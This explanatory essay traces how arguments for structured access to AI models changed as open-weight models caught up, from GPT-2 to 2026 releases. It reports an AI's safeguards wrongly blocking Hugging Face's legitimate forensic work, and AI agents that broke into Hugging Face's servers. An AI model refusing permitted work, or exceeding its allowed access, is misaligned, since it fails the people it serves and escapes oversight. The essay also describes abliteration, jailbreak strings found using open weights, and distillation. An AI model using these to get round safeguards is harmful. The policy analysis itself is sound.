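# How Advocates of Structured Access Revised Their Case as Open-Weight AI Models Neared the Frontier

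## Structured access and the models that narrowed the gap

Structured access means letting people use an AI model through a service that limits who may use it, for what, and whether they can alter or copy it. The developer keeps the model in order to block dangerous uses while still offering safe ones. The usual alternative is to publish the model as a file that anyone may download.

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the approach when a handful of companies held the most capable language models and few outsiders had anything close. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China soon published increasingly capable downloadable models, and by 2026 the best of these were within months of the best models available only through a service. Advocates of structured access had first argued that control would keep dangerous capabilities away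 from people who would misuse them. As the gap narrowed, they argued that it would give defenders a head start, and that the power to monitor users and cut them off mattered most where misuse could be catastrophic.

### Weights, and what a downloaded copy allows

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. Training, which is slow and expensive, adjusts the weights until those predictions become good, and they contain everything the model has learned. Moonshot AI's largest model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3* (2026). At four bits each, they would take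 up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can run and modify it, which is what matters for misuse.

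With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Because every request goes through the provider, it can require an account, filter questions and answers, keep records, ban a customer, or change the model at any time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the service.

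None of this works on a downloaded copy, which the holder runs on private or rented machines where the developer can't see it. The holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, for far less than the original training cost. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its own records without sending them to anyone, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

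A standard technique for removing refusals, called abliteration, finds the internal activity that goes with a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. CBS News found that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search word "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told the broadcaster that every open-weight model has such a version. Copies without refusals are clearly not rare, although the count includes weak models and Garraghan has a commercial interest in his claim.

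The developer also can't take back copies of the weights. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. They describe the inability to withdraw a model as a danger, while Mistral presents it as a reason to buy. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, told Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that nobody could ever cut off access to the company's new model once copies of its weights had spread across the internet. That would reassure a bank worried about losing its supplier, but it would also prevent police from cutting off a criminal's access.

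Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Mistral planned compressed versions of its Large 4 to run on four to eight of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. A laptop can't meet these requirements, but a company, a government or anyone with the money to rent a cluster could. Users without a cluster can go to a firm that hosts open-weight models for others.

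A capability can also leave a closed service through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. A provider can forbid the practice and look for accounts that seem to be collecting answers for training, but the answers it sells to any customer can be used this way. The Trump administration has considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. If the accusation is right, some of the catching up happened through the services that were supposed to keep the models under control.

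### Who has argued for structured access

The advocates of structured access come from several groups. The first were researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that began in Oxford, where Shevlane worked on the idea. By then, OpenAI had put something like it into practice by offering its GPT-3 models only to approved users. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. Anthropic has never released the weights of its Claude models. Policy analysts joined later, including Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, who want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can contain its risks.

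Some people used the term for other purposes. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends structured access as a way for universities to study models they cannot afford to build. This is an argument for widening access, and it would hold even if no model were dangerous.

When "the case for structured access" changes, one person may have changed position, or someone new may be making a different argument under the same name. By the summer of 2026, the companies' positions had moved far apart. In July, more than 70 firms signed a letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. OpenAI first abstained and then signed. Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous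 capabilities were a public good. Axios reported that he wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, tighter controls on chip exports, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He conceded that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition. A closed-model company's safety argument here also serves its commercial interest, which is a reason to check the argument against evidence from people with no commercial stake.

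### The releases that mattered

The table lists the main open-weight releases from 2023 to late 2026, each alongside the closed model it was compared with. The comparison does not mean the two models were found to be equal.

| Weights available | Model and developer | Closed model it was compared with, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 (leak in March) | LLaMA, Meta | GPT-3, by Meta, which reported better results on most tests from a much smaller model |
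| July 2023 | Llama 2, Meta | ChatGPT, by Meta, using human raters |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mistral | None: Mistral set it against Llama 2 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral | GPT-3.5, by Mistral, which claimed equal or better results on most tests |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by Meta, which called it competitive |
| September 2024 | Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | GPT-4o, by Alibaba, but for a version it kept behind its own service |
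| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | OpenAI's o1, by DeepSeek, which claimed similar performance |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by Moonshot AI, which placed it behind both overall |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by Z.ai, with mixed results |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4, Mistral | GPT-6 Astra, in early results, apparently Mistral's own, that Journal du Net reported: behind in software engineering, ahead in legal work |

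The first of these models, Meta's LLaMA, became openly available by accident. Meta meant it for researchers, who had to apply for the weights, but about a week after the announcement somebody put a copy on a file-sharing network. Meta had vetted the recipients, but because it gave them the file itself, one careless or defiant recipient was enough to make it public. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta published its weights deliberately.

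The lower rows of the table compare open-weight models with closed models that were newer at the time. Meta measured the first LLaMA against GPT-3, which was almost three years old. By January 2025, DeepSeek was comparing R1 with a model that OpenAI had released in full only the month before. But progress was uneven. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models lagged by 5 to 22 months depending on the task, and they note that DeepSeek then narrowed the gap while Meta's Llama 4 disappointed.

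Nearly every comparison in the table comes from the open model's developer, which chooses the tests and settings and has an incentive to make its model look good. There is some outside evidence for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, largely confirmed Moonshot's results but found that K3 made things up more often than its predecessor. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes blind tests in which developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Moonshot's own claims were more modest. Its table shows K3 ahead of both closed rivals on one long programming test, with 42 points to 35 for Fable 5 and 39 for Sol, but well behind Fable 5 on a test of expert knowledge,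 43.5 to 53.3. Moonshot also admits to a noticeable gap in how the models feel to use. It released the weights later in the month of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

GLM-5.3 is a more awkward case for anyone who wants to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, because Z.ai trained it to find security flaws. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives results for several stages of an attack. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for Sol. Its lead over Fable 5 is about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run of GLM-5.3, and could easily be due to chance. The closed models were far ahead at the harder task of turning a flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, against 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5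 for Sol. On ExploitGym, with six hours per task, it solved 130 of 869 tasks, while Fable 5 solved 247 and Sol 293. Z.ai's notes on that test describe only runs of Chinese models, so the closed models may have worked under different conditions.

Both companies' tables list Fable 5 "with fallback". According to Moonshot's notes, on one test this means that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy. Some of the scores may therefore understate what Fable 5 could do without its restrictions. The comparison is still fair for somebody choosing between the two products, since the restricted version is the one on sale, but it may overstate how far open-weight developers have caught up.

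Outside evidence on GLM-5.3 is thinner and concerns programming. The model ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test built on difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The speed of its improvement seems hard to dispute. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training, yet the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai says the cyber capability grew faster than it expected.

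Z.ai responded by adopting structured access as a temporary step before releasing the weights. It held them back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, while admitting that it could not govern how people used or modified the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mistral took a similar approach with Large 4, which it opened on 6 October through a monitored service that blocked malicious requests, with a separate channel for security firms and state authorities. It planned to publish the weights three weeks later. They came out on 29 October, judging by the date of Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

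In July 2026, Hugging Face wanted help working out what OpenAI's own AI agents had done after breaking into its servers. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which was already free to download. Hugging Face had a good reason to ask, but an attacker who meets the same refusal can also download GLM-5.2. The incident raises the question of what a closed provider achieves by controlling access to its model when anyone can download a similar one.

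## The original case: keeping dangerous capabilities from misusers

The case for structured access grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019. The model had been trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could write about a page of coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried its researchers, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

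### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and by November it had released them all, smallest first. It had not announced this schedule at the start. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted what it called "staged release" in May, revising its decision to withhold the model.

| Month in 2019 | Number of weights | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a version much weaker than the full model |
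| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the largest version, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and outside partners had by then studied misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | It was only slightly more convincing than the August version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI wanted the pauses between releases to give researchers time to study each version and the public time to grow warier of what it read. Four academic partners got early access to the larger versions. With the final release, OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell University study had rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist,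 jihadist and anarchist material and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology.

The nine-month delay produced useful research on detecting the model's text but no reliable detector. OpenAI's detector recognised output from the largest version about 95% of the time, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a website checked a million posts written by people, a 5% error rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, while a 0.1% rate would flag 1,000.

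OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 anyway, partly because nobody seemed to be misusing the smaller ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. OpenAI found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and it had died down by May. According to the report, this method could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals. It also couldn't show what people would do with the largest version, because they didn't have it yet.

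By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that the model could be replicated. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the larger ones.

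OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, the first prominent decision to hold back a language model, was already partly an attempt to buy time. In its February announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish it. It said that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

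### GPT-3 behind a service

In June 2020, OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, a much more capable successor. It withheld the weights and let approved customers use the model through an API, starting with a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3, and only one concerned misuse. Selling access would pay for research. The model was also so expensive to run that smaller businesses could benefit from it only through a service. Finally, OpenAI couldn't predict what people would do with the model, and it wanted to be able to restrict access if a use turned out to be harmful.

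Before a customer's application went live, OpenAI asked who would use it, how open-ended it was, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI worried more about tools that would write any amount of text on any subject than about tools with a narrow purpose. It said it would cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause).

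OpenAI learned from two years of running the service that it had been guarding against the wrong kinds of misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had expected political disinformation to be a prominent problem, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's answers to prevent long fake articles, then found in a trial that the limit barely changed how often people broke the rules.

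OpenAI would have learned much less by publishing the weights. But it could count only the people it caught, it gave no breakdown of the hundreds it had caught, and it was selling the service whose safety it was describing. By 2022, it had dropped its waiting list, so people in supported countries could sign up directly. Safety now depended less on choosing users beforehand and more on catching misusers afterwards.

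### Shevlane's argument

Shevlane turned this practice into a general theory. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which parts of a project, such as the weights, code or methods, to publish. Shevlane thought they should instead ask how to structure access to the technology.

Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and on a suitable computer it can write an essay or sort messages by political view. An owner can let someone use the tool without handing over the information needed to make another. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order. The customer gets the DNA but not the printer, and the laboratory can screen each order for anything that might help to make a weapon.

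Developers who can only choose which information to publish have a harder time preventing misuse. Partial disclosure works for facts, because a patient can reveal one diagnosis and keep another private. But a model's contents are more like a set of instructions with many applications, some good and some bad. Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good applications but too little for the bad ones.

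His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive or biased replies. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to get text from it. People who found a substitute online could use the chatbot for anything, including whatever had worried Microsoft, while everyone else could not use it at all, even for useful purposes. At best, the missing code selected for determined users, who were not necessarily responsible ones.

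Shevlane classes the staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure for similar reasons. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but also at nearly everything else, so model size was a crude way to separate harmful from harmless uses. OpenAI controlled how much it released and when, but not what people did with the files afterwards. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let people use it there, so Shevlane counts that service as an early example of structured access.

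Structured access in his sense requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are in the software, and others are in the procedures around it. A developer who didn't want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data or turn away customers who planned to use it for diagnosis. Turning customers away may be easier, and it leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

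Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. Without this protection, users could retrain the model to remove the use controls, or use its training code and data to build a new version without them. So the developer has to keep the weights and training code private and guard its servers against theft. It also has to limit how many questions each user can ask, to hinder distillation.

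All this is possible in principle for a model on the user's own computer. Shevlane describes experimental methods that make a model work properly only with a secret key, or that add weights which have no effect unless someone alters them, in which case they ruin the model's performance. He considers local control difficult and worth attempting mainly where there is no alternative, as in a self-driving car that can't rely on an internet connection.

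Hosting the model in the cloud, on its own or rented servers, gives the developer much more control over how the model is used. OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could also allow a narrow product while forbidding a broad one. In Shevlane's example, a company builds a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. Its software places each customer's question after a few sample exchanges, one of which shows the chatbot declining a question about an American election. GPT-3 continues the pattern, and OpenAI can see from the incoming text whether the company has quietly widened the chatbot's scope. Cloud hosting can also keep some of the advantages of openness, because the developer can let outsiders fine-tune the model or study its inner workings remotely.

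Later advocates centred their case on monitoring and revocability (the power to withdraw a capability or a user's access). Shevlane's chapter already includes both, as ways to prevent misuse. A rule against spam has little effect if nobody can see the spam or stop the spammer, and a developer who can't foresee every harm needs a way to correct mistakes.

Shevlane develops the second point in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post about the work. He invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent they are already irreversible. Structured access might let researchers understand a model before its spread around the world becomes irreversible. This comes close to the argument for a head start, although he doesn't say how long the interval would be or what would end it.

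In an online discussion of *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a reader objected to monitoring on the grounds that people with forbidden purposes have every reason to hide them. Someone suggested in reply that better AI would help automate the monitoring, but conceded that a user's questions and the model's answers wouldn't always reveal enough. For instance, a request to polish a sales email may look the same whether or not the product exists.

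### Other developers

Even if these controls worked perfectly and no customer could misuse, alter or copy GPT-3, someone who wanted to produce spam could still download any equally good model that another developer had published. Shevlane's reproduction controls apply only to users of a particular system, so they don't stop a rival with its own chips, data and engineers from building a similar one.

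A service may even help the rival a little. Shevlane concedes in an endnote that anyone who uses a system learns that its capabilities are achievable. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the fast.ai website the day after OpenAI's announcement, argued that showing a problem can be solved is generally harder than the engineering that follows. If so, OpenAI had given away the most valuable information about GPT-2 before it decided what to do with the weights. The argument fits GPT-2 well, since students could replicate the model. It is weaker for a model that is very expensive to train, because a rival may know what is possible and still be unable to afford the training.

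The chapter's aim of keeping dangerous capabilities scarce therefore depends on the undefended premise that either very few developers can build a comparable model or nearly all of those who can will restrict it. Shevlane had some reason to assume the first when he wrote. His post observes that universities were falling behind because they lacked industry's computing resources, and that developers had not shared many of the previous year's most capable models at all.

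He also proposes government standards for releasing restricted models and a central organisation to host them, which would make the second possibility more likely. But he offers these ideas mainly to help small laboratories and to answer the worry that structured access gives developers too much power. He does not discuss a capable developer that stays outside the scheme. A government standard would have limited force abroad, and most of the developers that later narrowed the gap were in China, outside the reach of American or European law unless they did business in those markets.

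An earlier paper by Shevlane and Dafoe, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), asked whether publishing AI research that people could misuse would help attackers more than defenders. Many of GPT-2's critics had borrowed their answer from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. One of the Brown students complained that OpenAI was taking several months, when a software company often gets about one month to fix a flaw.

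Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy with software was misleading. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Harmful uses of AI tend to exploit social habits, which nobody can update that way. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, and it would be hard to persuade everyone to stop. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were considering only misuse, and accepted that the wider benefits of publishing might still outweigh the harm.

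Shevlane and Dafoe's calculation includes what they call counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it when a different research group publishes the same thing. The third route is almost the same as the problem of the rival developer, but Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should leave it out of their decision. Researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", rather than consider the effect of a single publication.

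This rule makes sense because if each group is allowed to publish on the grounds that another soon will, all of them will publish, even if every one would have preferred that nobody did. A profession trying to agree on common standards has to rule that excuse out. But a rule about how researchers ought to act doesn't predict what their restraint will achieve. If others ignore the rule, a developer that follows it will prevent much less misuse than the calculation suggests.

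The omission matters most for the people whom control over weights is meant to stop. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the biggest difference to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of research but could not have produced it. They note that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. They answer the objection that hostile states could build their own language models by pointing to the many weaker wrongdoers who could not. That is a fair reply until any developer publishes an equivalent model, which the weaker wrongdoers could then download.

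OpenAI had treated the same consideration in the opposite way. When it released the second version of GPT-2 in May 2019, one factor in its decision was how likely others were to publish similar models, and when. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the effect of one laboratory's choice often depends on what other laboratories choose. They admitted that before announcing GPT-2 they hadn't known whether or how soon others would publish something similar, and that they mostly couldn't find out how far attempts to replicate it had got. They proposed that laboratories talk to one another more before publishing, though this could help only with laboratories willing to do so.

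In a March 2024 submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the capabilities then at the frontier, often available to only a few at first, would eventually spread widely.

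## Narrowing the claim to the most capable models, 2023–2024

Shevlane had presented structured access as a way to deploy AI models in general. By the summer of 2023, that position was hard to maintain because LLaMA had leaked, Meta had published Llama 2, and Stability AI, EleutherAI and other organisations were publishing large models. Advocates now argued for structured access only above some level of capability, which they conceded existing models had arguably not reached.

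Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out this narrower claim in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* in September 2023. Many of the 22 authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Foundation models, which include most language models, are models that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper used "open-source" for any model with freely downloadable weights. The authors accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm in most software and AI development. But they thought that for some highly capable models likely to appear soon, the risks of publishing the weights might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially".

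### Which models, and for how long

Seger and colleagues call a model highly capable if it performs well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They focus mainly on extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to the key functions of society. For example, a model might help untrained people obtain a biological weapon or help attackers shut down a power grid. To indicate the scale, they cite an earlier suggestion of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

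They deliberately avoided the word "frontier" because the frontier moves. If the best model in the world can help a novice make a pathogen, it can still do so two years later, when it may be mediocre by comparison. They therefore wanted developers to be cautious about releasing such a model even after better ones appeared. This policy aim is a fixed-capability target, which applies to any model with a given level of ability, however old it is. A frontier target would apply to whichever models were the most capable at the time.

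The paper did not define the level of capability at which a model became too dangerous. A footnote said the paper was neither claiming that existing models were too risky nor predicting how risky the next generation would be. Elsewhere, the paper called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks. These statements are compatible, since people can prepare for a danger without predicting it, but a developer could not use them to tell whether a particular model was too dangerous.

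The most specific warning these advocates cite came from Anthropic, which had tested its Claude model with biosecurity experts. Anthropic reported that models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become serious within two to three years. Anthropic knew its own model well, but it also sold closed models.

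The words "at least not initially" left room for a later release. A model might become safe to publish once society was more resilient and developers had better safety mechanisms. But Seger and colleagues didn't estimate how long this would take. Bernardi and colleagues didn't make society's adaptation the centre of an argument until 2024.

### Why open release might favour attackers

Seger and colleagues give several examples of how an attacker benefits from having the weights. Stability AI published its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a safety filter that users could remove by deleting one line of code. A user can also fine-tune a model to restore an ability that the developer removed, or to add a new one.

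Open weights can even help people attack closed models. Researchers used the weights of the open models Vicuna and Llama 2 to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers did not have.

Running a model is also much cheaper than training one. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent enough chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Some attacks might need only a few useful answers, such as the location of one serious flaw in a power station's control software.

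After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't make anyone install a correction. People usually want updates to ordinary software because they make it work better, but a safety update to a model often makes it do less. Someone who uses an image generator for nude art, for example, has a reason to keep the old version. *Deployment Corrections*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposal for restricting or withdrawing models after an incident, says its measures are largely unenforceable for models such as Llama 2.

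For these reasons, and following Shevlane and Dafoe, Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable models would tend to help attackers more than defenders, though they expected the balance to vary with the model and its use.

Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that an equally powerful model could in theory have cost $450,000 by September 2022. If the price of a given capability falls by nine-tenths in about two years, many more developers can soon afford it, which makes it hard to keep scarce. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to restrain developers who would not restrain themselves, using licences, fines or liability for the harm their models caused.

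### Substitutes for openness

Restricting a model has drawbacks, even if publishing it is risky. Seger and colleagues examined three benefits of openness and proposed other ways to achieve each one.

Openness lets outsiders examine a model and find problems that the developer missed. A developer could instead give access to auditors, or to red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 this way before its release. Developers could also pay members of the public to report safety failures. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 worth of API credit in total, and received more than 1,500 submissions. It learned which methods of attack were common, but few reports described a problem that its own testers had not already found.

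Another proposal was to release increasingly powerful versions of a model through a service and observe how people misused them. If the developer had to add many safeguards between versions, it would have good reason not to publish the weights, since users could then remove those safeguards. This approach is more informative than the staged release of GPT-2, where OpenAI could only search public forums for signs of misuse.

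The second benefit was faster progress, especially in new applications, since anyone could adapt an open model to a new purpose. Developers could preserve some of this benefit by letting outsiders connect their own software to a closed model, or by sending the weights to customers whose identity and plans they had checked. But weights sent to approved users could easily leak, as LLaMA's already had.

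An ordinary API is often enough for safety researchers to measure how frequently a model gives dangerous answers, but they need almost complete access to study how it works inside. Seger and colleagues proposed special research services that would allow trusted groups to fine-tune a model and examine it more closely. They admitted that the developer could then influence what researchers studied by deciding what to let them see. An independent body might have to allocate access instead.

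Advocates of structured access were less persuaded by the claim that openness would speed up the development of more powerful models. Training a leading model already cost $10 million to $100 million, which most outsiders could not afford, and it was not clear that faster progress of this kind would benefit the world.

The third benefit was spreading control over AI beyond a few companies. Seger and colleagues thought open weights helped most with control over the development of new products and least with decisions about how society should govern AI. A person who downloads Llama 2 gets no say in what Meta builds next, and Meta can use other people's improvements in its own products. For wider control, Seger and colleagues suggested citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with democratically chosen members, or a special share in the company that could outvote all the others and would be held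 by a trust run by representatives of the public.

The substitutes for outside testing are fairly convincing, since developers had already tried some of them. The substitutes for shared control are weaker, because most require a company to give up power or a government to take it away. A downloaded model gives its user some independence without either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) also points out that researchers can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once the provider retires it. Some research, such as simulating how people abuse one another online, requires a model without safety filters.

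Seger and colleagues acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. They described their position as "make open-source decisions with care", which is much more modest than arguing that models should be closed by default. But they wanted developers to consider other forms of release by default if they found that a model posed significant threats that its benefits did not outweigh.

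Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, defined the most capable models differently. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 guidelines, all of which apply to frontier models under restricted release. The coalition recommended restricting access to frontier models until their developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards. It also wrote guidelines for developers who published the weights of less advanced models.

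Partnership on AI defines frontier models as those that significantly advance on the current state of the art. It lists Llama, ChatGPT, Claude and even GPT-4 as examples of the category below frontier models. Because the threshold rises with the state of the art, a model can leave the restricted category when competitors catch up, even though it remains just as capable of causing harm.

### Marginal risk

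Kapoor and colleagues published the main challenge to the narrower claim in February 2024. The group of 25 included academics at Princeton and Stanford and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, two companies with an interest in openness. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records that several of them had already raised the central idea in a Stanford policy brief.

Kapoor and colleagues agreed with Seger and colleagues that developers can't take back published weights or reliably monitor how people use them. But this alone doesn't show that publishing a model makes the world more dangerous. A model may write accurate attack instructions that anyone could already find with a search engine. They therefore wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology.

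Their six-step framework is based on methods that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. The studies they examined included one by Julian Hazell, a co-author of Seger's, on whether language models could help criminals with spear phishing, a form of fraud that uses emails written for particular victims.

| Step | What a researcher has to establish | What Kapoor and colleagues found in Hazell's study |
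|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A clear threat: low-skilled scammers who plan the fraud and leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm this misuse already does without open-weight models | Examples of successful scams, but no wider estimate of the harm |
| Existing defences | How well society already prevents it | A brief discussion, with little on how well email services and operating systems block scams |
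| Marginal risk | What open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences | No analysis of whether they would help scammers get past those protections |
| New defences | How easily people could respond to the added risk | Some possible defences that use AI, but no analysis of whether anyone needs them |
| Assumptions | What is uncertain and what the analysis takes for granted | No explicit discussion |

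A language model can write a convincing personal email very cheaply, but the scammer still has to get it past a spam filter and persuade the victim to send money or reveal a password. The model may not help the scammer much if writing the emails was already cheap, or if the filter blocks them whoever wrote them. It would help more if the effort of writing had been limiting the number of scams. Even with a good filter, more emails might get through because scammers sent more. Researchers can't tell how much this matters by judging the quality of the emails alone.

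They would also need to compare the open-weight model with a closed one, since a scammer can disguise a request or otherwise get around a closed model's safeguards. Structured access reduces the risk only to the extent that it stops requests an open-weight model would answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. One of the six was the paper by Seger and colleagues, which discussed cyberattacks but offered no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to any, and did not compare those models with closed models or the internet. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it was not enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk.

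Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar verdict on a study of pathogens, which matters more to the argument about extreme risks. In that study, Gopal and colleagues had asked whether publishing the weights of future models would give many people access to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Gopal's group identified the threat clearly but didn't compare the model's information with what was available online or consider controls on buying the necessary materials. Two other studies had found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in obtaining such information. Those findings were good evidence against alarm about the models of early 2024, but Gopal and colleagues were asking about later ones.

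The one complete study concerned computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Thiel and colleagues found that realistic ones made up less than 1% of the abuse material shared on the forums they studied, and that most computer-generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion. They also examined how an increase in such images would burden the police and moderators, and why the available defences might fail.

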